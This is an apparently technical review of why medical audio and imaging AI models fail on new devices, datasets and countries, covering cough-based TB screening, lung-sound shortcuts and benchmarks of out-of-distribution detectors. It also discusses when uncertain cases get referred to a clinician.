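The table shows results for the neural networks. Simpler models that used hand-designed features or a pre-trained audio network scored between 0.63 and 0.71 on their own datasets and also did worse on other datasets. The choice of datasets affected the scores much more than the choice of model.

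The Zambian model's results on TBscreen are hard to explain by microphones alone. The same three devices recorded both kinds of cough, yet the model scored 0.74 on forced coughs and 0.63 on passive ones. People in Zambia had also coughed on request, so the type of cough may have mattered more than the equipment. The 0.74 is very uncertain, though, because no microphone's forced-cough set included more than about six people without TB.

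To see what separated the datasets, Zhang and colleagues passed the coughs through CLAP, a network pre-trained on general audio, and measured the distance between the features of different groups of recordings. Groups from different datasets or devices were often far apart, while people with and without TB in the same dataset were often close together. On a two-dimensional map of individual coughs, the datasets formed broad clusters. A detector using such features might therefore detect a change of dataset quite easily, although the researchers didn't test one.

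### Risk scores that follow the country

In CODA, the country, the phone and the TB rate are linked. In the three countries used for training, the share of participants with TB was 48% in Madagascar, where coughs were recorded on a Motorola phone, 40% in Vietnam (OPPO) and 16% in Tanzania (Nokia). A program that ignored the coughs and ranked these participants by phone model would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.63. Zhang and colleagues' CODA models scored 0.63 and 0.64, even though they had balanced the training data across countries to discourage this shortcut.

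The researchers tested for the shortcut directly by reproducing the best-performing model from the CODA TB DREAM Challenge, a competition based on the full dataset. They balanced people with and without TB during training but did not balance countries. They then compared the model's average predicted probability of TB in each country with that country's TB rate.

Among people with a cough but no TB, the model's average predicted probability of TB was about 12 percentage points higher for every 10-point increase in a country's TB rate (slope 1.20). The TB rate accounted for 95% of the variation between countries (R² = 0.95). Among people with TB, the slope was 1.30 and R² was 0.89. With one fixed threshold, the model would label nearly everyone from a high-prevalence country as having TB and nearly everyone from a low-prevalence country as not having it.

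These regressions have at most seven points, one per country, so a high R² is weaker evidence than it would be with more. Some of the pattern could also be real, because where TB is common, more people without active disease may have lungs scarred by an earlier infection.

A more cautiously designed version of the model reduced both slopes to 0.33, with R² of 0.75 for people without TB and 0.84 for people with it. This version used a simpler network, excluded frequencies above 8,000 Hz, trimmed the silence around each cough and balanced the training data by country as well as TB status. Because these all changed together, the comparison doesn't show which one helped. It also can't separate the effect of the phone from that of the clinic or the patients, because all three varied by country.

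### Population or equipment?

*External validation of cough-based algorithms for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* (2026) tested the eleven models from the CODA challenge on 303 adults with a cough in Lima, Peru. Their ROC-AUCs fell from 0.689–0.743 in the challenge to 0.480–0.615 in Lima. The researchers point to population-specific factors that influence coughs and TB prevalence. The models did better in people aged 35 or over and in those who had previously had TB.

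Zhang and colleagues note that the Peruvian team followed a recording protocol that closely matched CODA's. They accept that the population probably explains some of the fall, but argue that differences in recording also contributed substantially.

Much of the drop could come from the loss of a shortcut rather than from the new phone. Recognising the country helps a model rank people in a test that mixes several countries, but not in Lima, where everyone comes from the same one. If this explains the drop, the challenge scores overstated how well the models recognised TB.

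To separate the effects of population and equipment, Zhang and colleagues built a model that used no audio and predicted TB from age, sex, smoking, HIV status, previous TB, cough duration, fever, weight loss and night sweats. When the model was trained on the Zambia data, its ROC-AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.65 on TBscreen and 0.66 on CODA. The audio model's fell from 0.76 to 0.63 on TBscreen's passive coughs and 0.58 on CODA. Because the clinical model's performance fell less, they conclude that differences in how the sound was recorded are probably the main reason the audio models failed.

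The figures don't fully support that conclusion. The clinical model used no microphone recordings and still lost about 0.1, so differences between populations can do considerable harm on their own. Populations may also differ in ways that change a cough but aren't among the nine facts. Zhang and colleagues themselves mention airway anatomy, body size and culturally shaped ways of coughing. Even the clinical relations were unstable, as smoking raised the predicted risk in the model trained on Zambia but lowered it in the other two.

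*Cough acoustic analysis using artificial intelligence*, a 2026 study of 605 adults, has the same difficulty with COVID-19. Models built in Lima and Montreal each did poorly on the other city's coughs. The acoustic features of coughs differed significantly between the cities, and people with other respiratory diseases also received different COVID-19 scores in the two cities. The researchers attribute the failure to differences between populations, but comparing two cities can separate the effects of patients from those of equipment only if both cities used the same devices in the same way.

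Zhang and colleagues tried several domain-generalisation methods, which train a model to rely on patterns that hold across data sources. None consistently improved performance on new datasets. ScanGen, the pathology method, learned from paired scans, in which the scanner varied while the disease stayed the same. In CODA, the device, country and TB rate vary together, so a method that removes signs of the device may also remove signs of the disease. OPERA, a foundation model pre-trained on respiratory sounds, didn't beat the other networks either.

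The drops in score are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose each model's settings using the same internal scores they report. The three datasets also define TB differently, and public releases sometimes contain only part of the original data. Zhang and colleagues did not study in depth which acoustic properties distinguish the devices. They still think coughs carry some information about TB, because scores on new datasets were often above chance.

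### When recruitment decides the microphone

Researchers who recruit patients in one place and healthy people in another may record the two groups on different equipment. *Tuberculosis Detection from Cough Recordings Using Bag-of-Words Classifiers* includes an extreme case, a test set that combines 315 people with TB from one dataset with 315 healthy people from another. A model could do well on it by recognising which dataset each recording came from. Mixing sources in this way can make a test easier, even though it is meant to check performance on unfamiliar recordings.

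The problem can persist even when participants are carefully matched. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026) looked for vocal signs of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of the airways. The researchers matched people with and without COPD by age and still found a difference in sound. They could not rule out the phone, microphone or room as its source, which they call the study's most substantive limitation. Patients may be recruited through clinics and healthy volunteers through other channels, so the recording equipment may differ between the groups even when their ages match.

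The paper includes only indirect checks. The number of recordings per person barely distinguished the groups (ROC-AUC 0.545), so they probably took part about equally. Removing the length of each sound from the model didn't change the result. Neither check tests the microphone, and the paper leaves open whether the signal is "respiratory or instrumental in origin".

*AI-enabled tuberculosis screening in a high-burden setting using cough sound analysis* (2025) describes a model as robust to background noise, recording time and differences between devices, and takes this as evidence that the model detects the disease. It also calls for validation in other regions. A model can work equally well on all the devices in one study and still fail on a device or in a country that the study didn't include.

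### Lung sounds from a new collection

ICBHI 2017, the lung-sound collection used to train Park and colleagues' model, has similar confounding. Kontogiannis, Tzamalis and Nikoletseas (2026) report in *Metadata-Conditioned Audio Transformers for Adaptive Respiratory Sound Classification* that one of the collection's four devices, an AKG C417L microphone, recorded 63% of the breathing cycles but more than 80% of those labelled as crackles. Since crackles make up 27% of all cycles, they must occur in at least 34% of the AKG cycles and at most 15% of the others. A model can therefore improve its guesses by recognising the microphone.

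The collection's official test set doesn't expose this shortcut, because over 80% of the crackles there were also recorded with the AKG microphone. Patient effects are also nearly impossible to separate from device effects, since 122 of the 126 patients were recorded on only one device. One stethoscope appears in the training set but never in the test set.

Along with each recording, Kontogiannis and colleagues gave a network the device, the position on the chest, the patient's age and body mass index, and the length of the breath. Its ICBHI score rose from 60.17 to 64.11. This score is the average of the percentage of normal breaths labelled normal and the percentage of abnormal breaths given the right abnormal label. The network may have used the device's identity to correct for the device's sound, as the researchers intended. It may also have learned that AKG recordings are more likely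 to contain crackles, which would also raise the score on the official test set.

Testing on another dataset can help tell these apart. In *Quality Adaptive Angular Margin Learning for Respiratory Sound Classification*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2026) compared six models trained on ICBHI and tested on SPRSound, a collection of children's lung sounds. A program that always output "normal" would get an ICBHI score of 50.

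| Model | Score on ICBHI | Normal breaths recognised, SPRSound | Abnormal breaths correctly labelled, SPRSound | Score on SPRSound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-Mix CL | 62.37 | 62.69% | 39.33% | 51.01 |
| SG-SCL | 61.71 | 81.06% | 22.62% | 51.84 |
| Audio-CLAP | 62.56 | 70.67% | 41.90% | 56.29 |
| BTS | 63.54 | 67.50% | 39.33% | 53.42 |
| QLung on AST | 62.01 | 82.48% | 33.99% | 58.23 |
| QLung on Audio-CLAP | 63.39 | 74.71% | 44.88% | 59.80 |

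All six models did worse on SPRSound, and the first two barely beat the program that always answers "normal". The models' percentages imply overall accuracies between 57% and 71%, lower than the 76.7% that program would get because most of SPRSound's breaths are normal. These accuracies are still far above the 2.10% that Park and colleagues' model scored on a different collection, which adds to the suspicion that something besides the device went wrong in that test.

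BTS adds a text description of the recording, including the stethoscope used, to the Audio-CLAP approach. The text raised the score on ICBHI by about one point but lowered it on SPRSound by almost three. A model that used the stethoscope as a shortcut would be expected to show this pattern, but it could also be chance, since scores on SPRSound varied by at least 3.5 points between training runs of Kim and colleagues' own models.

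SG-SCL takes the opposite approach and treats each stethoscope as a separate domain, so the network learns features that don't reveal the device. It did little better than Patch-Mix CL on SPRSound and missed more abnormal breaths. Like Zhang and colleagues' domain-generalisation methods, it could only learn from the devices in its training data, where device and diagnosis were linked.

Kim and colleagues' method, QLung, had the smallest drops, at just under four points. During training, it requires a clearer separation between classes for clean recordings than for noisy ones, which should stop the network from memorising noise. The comparison doesn't show whether QLung copes better with new microphones, because the patients' ages and the labels also changed. The researchers had to merge labels to fit ICBHI's four classes, for example by counting stridor, a harsh sound from the upper airway,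 as a wheeze.

### Heart sounds and free-text answers

Wang and colleagues tested StethoLM, their language model for heart and lung recordings, on four unfamiliar datasets. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each answer agreed with the reference. StethoLM's accuracy was 47.8% on familiar datasets and 25.2% on the unfamiliar ones.

Two of the unfamiliar datasets contain heart sounds. StethoLM's accuracy was 22.2% on CinC, a collection assembled from eight databases around the world, and 30.4% on BMD-HS, which covers heart valve diseases. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model with no special training in heart sounds, scored 21.5% on CinC and 20.9% on BMD-HS. StethoLM's specialised training gave it almost no advantage on CinC.

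Wang and colleagues also paired questions from the familiar datasets with the wrong recordings, and StethoLM still gave an acceptable answer 31.9% of the time. With no recording, it did so 28.5% of the time. It scored lower than both on unfamiliar data, at 25.2%, so it may have been getting little useful information from those sounds. However, the unfamiliar data came with different questions, and some questions are easier to guess than others. Answering without a recording is also a safety problem, because the model could give a plausible diagnosis when the stethoscope is disconnected.

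The drop can't be assigned to the microphone, because the patients' ages, the diseases and the recording methods differed too.

### A new inhaler, recorded by a watch

Patients often use inhalers incorrectly, and software can detect mistakes, such as a breath that is too short, from audio. Shariat Panah, Franciosi and colleagues (2025), in *Respiratory Inhaler Sound Event Classification Using Self-Supervised Learning*, trained a network to recognise the sounds of activating the inhaler, breathing in and breathing out. They trained it on recordings from a microphone attached to a pressurised inhaler and tested it on recordings of a dry-powder inhaler made with a smartwatch on the user's wrist.

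The network correctly identified 54% of the sounds, averaged over the three classes, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Networks trained on recordings from the dry-powder inhaler and watch scored 98%. The inhaler, microphone and placement all changed together, and the researchers name each as a possible cause of the gap.

The sampling rate also changed, from 8,000 Hz for the pressurised-inhaler recordings to 44,100 Hz for the watch. Recordings sampled at 8,000 Hz contain nothing above 4,000 Hz. The researchers converted both sets to 16,000 Hz, which kept sound up to 8,000 Hz in the watch recordings but could not restore the missing frequencies in the others. The test recordings therefore contained sound between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz, a range that was empty in the training recordings.

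A small amount of further training on the watch recordings largely fixed the problem.

| Further training on watch recordings | Activation recognised | Breathing out recognised | Breathing in recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 68% | 42% | 54% |
| 15 seconds | 45% | 98% | 97% | 80% |
| 1 minute | 87% | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| 4.5 minutes | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |

With only 15 seconds of labelled sound, the network recognised nearly all the breaths but fewer than half of the activations. The spray from a pressurised canister sounds different from the click of a dry-powder inhaler, so the network probably had to learn the new activation sound almost from scratch. Breaths sound more alike across the two inhalers, and the network's quick recovery on them suggests that it needed only a small adjustment for the new recording conditions.

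The study is small. Three people made the pressurised-inhaler recordings, and seven researchers made the others in a quiet room, using placebo inhalers. Fifteen seconds of audio covers about three uses of the inhaler, so a new user could easily record enough, but someone would still have to label the sounds.

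## Benchmarks of detectors on near and far data

Most of the imaging and audio experiments measured how a model's answers changed on a new device, without testing a detector. Benchmarks of detectors often measure how well a detector separates shifted inputs from familiar ones, but not how many of the shifted inputs the model gets wrong. In OpenMIBOOD, the medical benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues, 23 of 24 detectors were close to chance on tissue images from new scanners, yet several detected a new MRI scanner almost perfectly. Studies that measured both detection and performance found that how easily a shift is detected is often a poor guide to the harm it does.

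### Three imaging tasks and 24 detectors

Gutbrod and colleagues trained one classifier for each of three tasks and tested 24 detectors on each one, using 14 datasets in all. None of the detectors requires retraining the classifier.

The tissue classifier labels small images from breast-cancer slides as dividing cells, lookalikes or neither. Its shifted data include slides of the same cancer from two other scanners, slides of other human and canine tumours, and two far sets of cells from needle samples and cervical smears.

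The surgical classifier labels video frames of gallbladder operations by the instrument shown, or as having none. The near shift is smoke from heated tissue, not a new device. Other test frames show unfamiliar instruments, and the far sets show eye surgery and bowel polyps.

The brain classifier, trained on T1-weighted MRI scans from seven scanners, separates people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people. Gutbrod and colleagues tested the detectors on T1-weighted scans from an eighth scanner, the Siemens Vision, and on T2-weighted scans, which show the same tissues with different brightness. They also used brain scans showing strokes or tumours, CT scans of the brain, and MRI scans of the heart and abdomen.

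The table gives detection AUROCs for six of the detectors. The Mahalanobis detector in the third column uses only the network's last layer of features, whereas MDSEns combines Mahalanobis distances from all the layers. ViM combines the logits with a distance measured only in directions where the training data hardly vary.

| Test data | MDSEns | ViM | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Softmax confidence | Energy |
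|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue: new scanners | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Tissue: other tumours | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Tissue: far sets | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Surgery: smoke | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Surgery: unfamiliar instruments | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Surgery: far sets | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
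| Brain: new scanner | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Brain: T2-weighted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Brain: stroke, tumour or CT | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Brain: heart or abdomen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

### New scanners in the tissue images

The tissue results fit the claim that a change of device is harder to detect than an unrelated input. On the new scanners, 23 of the 24 detectors had AUROCs between 0.482 and 0.603; the exception was MDSEns, at 0.992. All 23 did better on other tumours and better still on the far sets.

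A detector with an AUROC of 0.6 would be of little use in a clinic because it would raise so many false alarms. Gutbrod and colleagues also report FPR95, whose meaning varies between papers. Their tissue values are all multiples of 1/251, and there were 251 familiar test images, so FPR95 here must be the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the shifted ones. To catch 95% of the images from the new scanners, MDSEns would wrongly flag about 2% of familiar images, while every other detector would wrongly flag at least 86%.

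MDSEns has an AUROC of 0.992 and the ordinary Mahalanobis detector 0.586, although both apply the same distance to the same network. The main difference is that MDSEns also uses the early layers, whose responses to edges and colours can reveal the scanner. Later layers combine these responses into features that help tell dividing cells from lookalikes, and nothing in training requires the network to keep information about the scanner.

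MDSEns also had an advantage in Gutbrod and colleagues' setup. Its layer weights come from a logistic regression fitted to a mixture of familiar and shifted examples. The researchers tuned the detectors on images of the other tumours, most of which also came from different scanners or laboratories, so MDSEns could have learned which layers reveal a change of equipment. The other detectors had at most one or two settings to tune on these data. A hospital without examples of future shifts might not get the same result.

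Gutbrod and colleagues call MDSEns's results potentially misleading because the detector seems to respond mainly to how an image was made. Five of the seven sets of other tumours also differ in equipment or staining, and MDSEns had an AUROC of at least 0.989 on all five. The other two come from the familiar scanner and institution, and its AUROC on them was only 0.715 and 0.738. To catch 95% of the tumours in those two sets, it would wrongly flag 84% to 87% of familiar images. Its average AUROC of 0.92 across the seven sets therefore overstates how well it recognises a new kind of tumour.

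This sensitivity is useful for detecting a new scanner, but the high average would mislead someone who wants warning of an unfamiliar disease on a familiar scanner.

### Surgical videos, where far data were harder

In the surgical benchmark, ViM had an AUROC of 0.811 on unfamiliar instruments but only 0.553 on the far sets. Of the 24 detectors, 19 did worse on the far sets than on the unfamiliar instruments.

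The classifier's "no instrument" class probably explains much of this. One far set contains 1,000 images of bowel polyps, only ten of which show an instrument, so "no instrument" is correct for the other 990. The classifier was more confident in that answer on the polyp images than on familiar frames. The last layer of the network may represent little besides the instrument, so images of the bowel and abdomen without one would have similar features there. ViM scored 0.50 on this set, while MDSEns, which has access to early layers, scored above 0.999.

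Detectors also made errors when the classifier was confident in a wrong answer. In one set of unfamiliar instruments, taken from robotic surgery on pigs, the classifier's average confidence was 94% on the instruments it labelled "grasper", compared with 79% on familiar frames it gave the same label. It seems to have used "grasper" as the default label for instruments that did not clearly fit another class.

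On frames with medium smoke, 21 of the 24 detectors scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate smoky frames as more familiar than clear ones. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the smoke is often faint and away from the instrument, where it has little influence on the classifier. That could explain scores near 0.5, but not the energy detector's score of 0.24.

The choice of videos better explains the very low scores. All 427 clear test frames come from one operation that was left out of training. The smoky frames come from that operation and the four used for training, so many of them show the same patients and views as the training frames, only with smoke. A detector could reasonably rate these as more familiar than clear frames from a new patient. The same problem affects the other surgical scores, because every comparison uses that one operation as the familiar data.

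### Brain scans, where a new scanner was easy to detect

Several feature-based detectors performed well on MRI. On the Siemens Vision scans, MDSEns scored 1.00, ViM and a nearest-neighbour detector both scored 0.98, and the ordinary Mahalanobis detector scored 0.93. To catch 95% of these scans, ViM would wrongly flag 11% of familiar ones and the Mahalanobis detector 22%. All four detected the T2-weighted scans perfectly.

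This is the benchmark's clearest evidence against the idea that device shifts are generally hard to detect. Early layers are not essential either, since ViM, the nearest-neighbour detector and the ordinary Mahalanobis detector use only the end of the network. However, the Siemens Vision stored its images in an unusual orientation, which Gutbrod and colleagues corrected before testing, and any trace of the correction would make the scans easier to detect.

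Softmax confidence and energy, by contrast, were close to chance on the new scanner. On the T2-weighted scans they scored about 0.2, because the classifier was usually more confident on these unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

The relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues proposed as a remedy, also did badly on the new scanner, with an AUROC of 0.52. In the worked example, it failed when the displaced feature was unrelated to the disease, and the classifier still gave the right answer. If the Siemens Vision mostly changes features that do not separate Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing, the detectors may be catching a shift that does little harm.

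Gutbrod and colleagues report performance only on familiar test data, where F1 was 0.82 for tissue, 0.80 for surgery and 0.74 for brain scans. Without accuracy on the new scanners, we can't tell whether the missed scanner changes did harm. Aubreville, who led the work on the MIDOG slides used in this benchmark, found that F1 for detecting dividing cells roughly halved on images from another scanner. However, those models had to find cells in larger images, whereas Gutbrod and colleagues' classifier sorts small images that already have a cell at the centre. Its accuracy might fall less, in which case some of the missed scanner changes would be harmless.

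### Choosing a detector or a "near" dataset

Developers often choose a detector by its results on everyday photographs. Gutbrod and colleagues tested all 24 detectors on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and the ranking differed from the one on medical images. SCALE, which adjusts the network's last features before calculating energy, was best at detecting unfamiliar kinds of object in ImageNet, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it averaged only 0.60 on the comparable medical sets. MDSEns scored 0.54 on photographs and 0.96 on medical images.

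In general, detectors that use features did better on medical images, and those that use the classifier's outputs did better on photographs. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, so the features of familiar images may form tighter groups. They leave this for further research.

The score also depends on which data a benchmark counts as near. Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, reported an average AUROC of 0.902 on near data and perfect scores on far data. Their detector is a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible transformation from the classifier's features to a simple bell-shaped distribution. This transformation lets the detector calculate how probable a new set of features is.

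The classifier recognises abdominal organs in CT slices that cut across the body, from MedMNIST, a collection of small images. Two of the four near sets are abdominal CT slices taken in other directions, from front to back or side to side. The other two, with AUROCs of 0.990 and 0.979, are chest X-rays, which differ in both imaging method and body part. If all four sets count equally towards the average of 0.902, the two CT sets must average about 0.82.

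The gap is larger for false alarms. To catch 95% of the images in each of the two X-ray sets, the detector would wrongly flag 4% and 7% of familiar images. The average over all four sets was 29%, which implies an average of about 53% for the CT slices. The detector would therefore look almost perfect on a benchmark that used only the X-rays as near data and unreliable on one that used only the CT slices, and neither benchmark would test a change of scanner.

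### Artefacts that detectors miss

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied the narrower question of which artefacts in an image a detector flags. They tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks, using artefacts such as ink on skin photographs. Detectors generally did better when the artefact resembled the part of the image that the classifier uses. On photographs of reddish skin lesions, for example, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

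The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walk through the scene.

The finding contradicts the usual assumption that inputs less like the training data are easier to detect. Red ink on a red lesion is closer in colour to the training data than black ink is, but it was easier to detect.

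Anthony and colleagues tested whether colour itself mattered, or only some difference that coincided with it, such as the size of the ink mark. They recoloured the colour charts that appear in some skin photographs, keeping the charts' shape and texture. Most detectors still did worse when the chart's colour was unlike the lesion's.

The researchers also trained one set of networks to recognise an enlarged heart on ordinary chest X-rays, where the heart is bright, and another set on copies in which they had darkened the heart. They then added small squares of different brightness to the test images. For networks trained on bright hearts, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell by an average of 6.3% as the squares went from bright to dark. For networks trained on dark hearts, it fell by 4.3% as the squares went from dark to bright. The same square could therefore be easier or harder to detect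 depending on what the network had learned.

On the real skin artefacts, feature-based detectors lost 7.1 percentage points of AUROC on average when the artefact's colour was unlike the lesion's, compared with 1.5 points for detectors that use the output or last layer. Anthony and colleagues found that colour changes tended to lie in feature directions where the training data already varied a lot. This likely explains the larger loss, because a large change in colour can then add little to the Mahalanobis distance.

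Removing five colour-sensitive directions from the features reduced the gap for several detectors. Random colour changes during training were less reliable, helping some detectors and harming others. Strong changes also lowered accuracy on familiar images by 5.5 points.

None of these tests involves a new camera, but the same mechanism could affect device shifts. A network trained on slides with many shades of stain has features that vary with colour. If a new scanner moves the colours along the same directions, a Mahalanobis detector may give the change little weight.

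Failing to detect black ink matters because the ink also makes the classifier less accurate. Anthony and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about 9 points on images with black ink and 20 points on images with purple ink. Across ink colours, the fall in accuracy had a correlation of only 0.39 with the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC, and this estimate is uncertain because there were so few colours.

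### CT settings and survival prediction

*CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both how much changes in CT settings harm predictions and how well detectors catch those changes. Its models use a CT scan to predict how soon a patient with head and neck cancer will die or the cancer will return. The scans came from 2,366 patients treated with radiotherapy between 2005 and 2017.

The researchers divided the scans by one setting at a time. For example, they trained models on scans with an exposure time of 1,000 milliseconds and tested them on scans with exposure times of 1,831 to 2,289 milliseconds. They did the same for pixel size, slice thickness and X-ray tube current. The four settings and four outcomes to predict gave 16 models, each with 100 familiar and 100 shifted test patients.

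The performance measure was the C-index, which resembles ROC-AUC. It is the share of usable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the one whose event came first, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The C-index fell in all 16 comparisons, by between 0.001 and 0.299. The largest fall, from 0.891 to 0.593, came from a change in exposure time when the model was predicting the spread of cancer to distant parts of the body.

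Some of these figures are based on very few events. Only 134 of the 2,366 patients had cancer return in nearby lymph nodes, so a test set of 100 would contain about six such patients. The comparisons also involve different patients. If the hospital changed its settings over the years, treatments and patients could have changed too, so the settings may not be the only cause of the falls.

Zhao and colleagues tested nine detectors, all of which use the model's outputs. Averaged over the four settings, their AUROCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.55 across detectors and outcomes. Some scored below 0.5 because these outputs do not mean the same thing as a classifier's. Detectors such as energy assume that familiar inputs produce large logits, but in these models familiar patients tended to have more negative logits than shifted ones. The benchmark does not test detectors that use early layers, such as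 MDSEns, so a better score may be possible.

The researchers' own baseline, HazardDev, averaged between 0.56 and 0.59. It uses the predicted hazard, the risk of an event in each period for a patient who has not yet had one. The score is the sum of the signed differences between the patient's hazard and the training average. Patients with unusually low predicted risk therefore get low scores, and the method flags only those with high predicted risk. Some of the flagged patients may be seriously ill people whose scans used familiar settings.

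The next table compares each fall in C-index with HazardDev's AUROC for the same shift.

| Outcome | Pixel size: fall / AUROC | Exposure time: fall / AUROC | Slice thickness: fall / AUROC | Tube current: fall / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.05 / 0.60 | 0.04 / 0.62 | 0.001 / 0.54 | 0.06 / 0.58 |
| Return at the original site | 0.13 / 0.61 | 0.05 / 0.65 | 0.05 / 0.53 | 0.14 / 0.55 |
| Return in nearby lymph nodes | 0.03 / 0.61 | 0.20 / 0.60 | 0.16 / 0.52 | 0.05 / 0.55 |
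| Spread to distant parts | 0.03 / 0.54 | 0.30 / 0.65 | 0.05 / 0.53 | 0.11 / 0.52 |

With a new exposure time, for example, HazardDev had an AUROC of 0.65 for both return at the original site and distant spread, but the C-index fell by 0.05 for the first and 0.30 for the second. Over all 16 cases, the correlation between the fall in C-index and the AUROC was 0.26, or 0.05 when calculated from ranks. With only 16 points, a 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about −0.3 to 0.7, so a moderate relation is possible, but these results don't support using the detector's score to estimate the harm.

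### Scoring a detector by the accuracy it protects

A detector that is better at identifying images from a new scanner can be worse at flagging the classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier receives 50 images from an old scanner and gets 2 wrong, then 50 from a new scanner and gets 12 wrong. Its overall accuracy is 86%. Detector A always gives images from the new scanner higher scores than images from the old one, so its AUROC for detecting the new scanner is 1. Detector B gives its highest scores to the 14 images the classifier got wrong, and its other scores don't depend on the scanner. Its detection AUROC is 0.60.

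If the clinic withholds the 14 answers with the highest scores, detector B removes every error. Detector A removes 14 images from the new scanner more or less at random, including 3 or 4 errors on average. Accuracy on the remaining 86 images is 100% with detector B and about 88% with detector A. A benchmark that measures only detection AUROC would rank detector A above detector B, even though B is better for this purpose.

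Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of score on fetal ultrasound images in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. The main classifier identifies whether an image shows a standard view of the abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest. They trained it on about 7,200 images from advanced scanners, then tested it on images from another site with similar scanners and on images from African clinics with less advanced equipment. Accuracy fell at the second site and further on the African images.

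The detectors in this study measure a network's uncertainty, and the network does not have to be the main classifier. Wong and colleagues trained other networks on the same images to identify the scanner, the type of ultrasound image or the mother's weight group. They trained 160 networks in total, five for each combination of four tasks and eight ways of measuring uncertainty.

Networks trained to identify the scanner were best at detecting images from the other site and from the African clinics, for almost every measure of uncertainty. Learning that task probably makes a network sensitive to texture and noise, as the early layers were in the tissue benchmark. Harm and ease of detection do sometimes increase together, since both were greater for the African images than for those from the other site.

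The best task depended on the kind of shift. Networks trained on the four standard views were by far the best at detecting images of other body parts from the original dataset, but the scanner networks were slightly better on those from the second site. Wong and colleagues suggest that some of the second-site images were taken with different probes or settings, so the scanner networks may have detected the equipment instead of the anatomy.

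They then used each detector to decide when the main classifier should withhold its answer. For every cut-off, they plotted accuracy on the answered images against the share of images answered. The area under this curve is larger when a detector removes wrong answers before right ones. On this measure, the view classifier's own uncertainty was generally better than the scanner networks' uncertainty, although the scanner networks were better at detecting the shift.

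One of the paper's reviewers found this unsurprising, because a classifier's own uncertainty should be a better guide to its mistakes than another network's uncertainty about the scanner. Wong and colleagues replied that researchers routinely choose detectors by how well they "predict-the-dataset", which can lead them to choose the wrong one for withholding doubtful answers. The measure comes from Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh's 2024 benchmark on everyday photographs.

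### Should a detector flag a scanner that the model can handle?

OpenOOD v1.5, a later version of the benchmark for everyday photographs, includes a test in which familiar classes in a new style count as familiar data. A detector loses points for flagging them, so systems score higher if they both generalise and detect unfamiliar classes. In a clinic, flagging a scan that the classifier would get right wastes a clinician's time.

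Lotfi and colleagues follow similar reasoning in a second benchmark, on brain tumours. Of its 155 familiar test scans, 80 come from a hospital in Bern that supplied no training data. The researchers treat these 80 as new but relevant scans that the model should accept. But they count scans with simulated noise, movement or other faults as shifted, so their boundary between familiar and shifted scans depends on the kind of change.

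Gutbrod and colleagues disagree, because medical data are often too scarce to train a model that works with every scanner. They also want to score detection and generalisation separately, because a combined score makes it harder to see which one failed. Zhao and colleagues likewise want clinicians to know that a prediction may be unreliable before it affects a patient's care.

When a new scanner arrives, nobody knows yet whether the model is accurate on its images, so a warning gives staff a reason to check the model's answers against correct diagnoses. If accuracy has fallen, they can stop using the model on that scanner or retrain it. If accuracy has held up, further warnings are mostly a burden. For example, if the model is right on 95% of the new scanner's images and the detector flags all 200 images from one day, staff would have to review 190 correct answers to catch 10 errors.

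Wong and colleagues propose choosing a detector according to its use. The detector that best recognises a shift should be used to monitor incoming data for changes, and the one that best separates wrong answers from right ones should be used to select which patients' results need a clinician. On this view, both sides of the dispute can be correct about different uses, and a single detection AUROC isn't enough to choose a detector for both.

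For many scanner changes, the first use may not require a detector. Medical image files normally record the scanner and its settings, and Zhao and colleagues used this information to divide their CT scans. Software could compare it with a list of devices on which the hospital has already tested the model. These records do not list ink or colour charts, which is partly why Anthony and colleagues chose them, so only a detector that examines the image could give a warning. The same may apply to coughs recorded on phones, whose signal processing Zhang and colleagues describe as undocumented.

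## Experiments on sending uncertain cases to a clinician

A classifier can get an image wrong because it came from a new scanner, because the disease is at an early stage or because the patient moved. A referral system is meant to catch errors whatever their cause, by letting the classifier keep the cases it is confident about and sending the rest to a clinician. On familiar data, this usually raises accuracy on the cases the classifier keeps. On data from other hospitals or countries, some methods still work, but others do no better than referring cases at random, and a few keep the cases they should refer. Results from 2025 and 2026 are as mixed as earlier ones.

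### How a referral curve works

To draw a referral curve, researchers rank the cases by uncertainty, remove the least certain and measure accuracy or ROC-AUC on the rest. They repeat this at higher referral rates. The curve rises if the model tends to make more errors on the cases it is less certain about.

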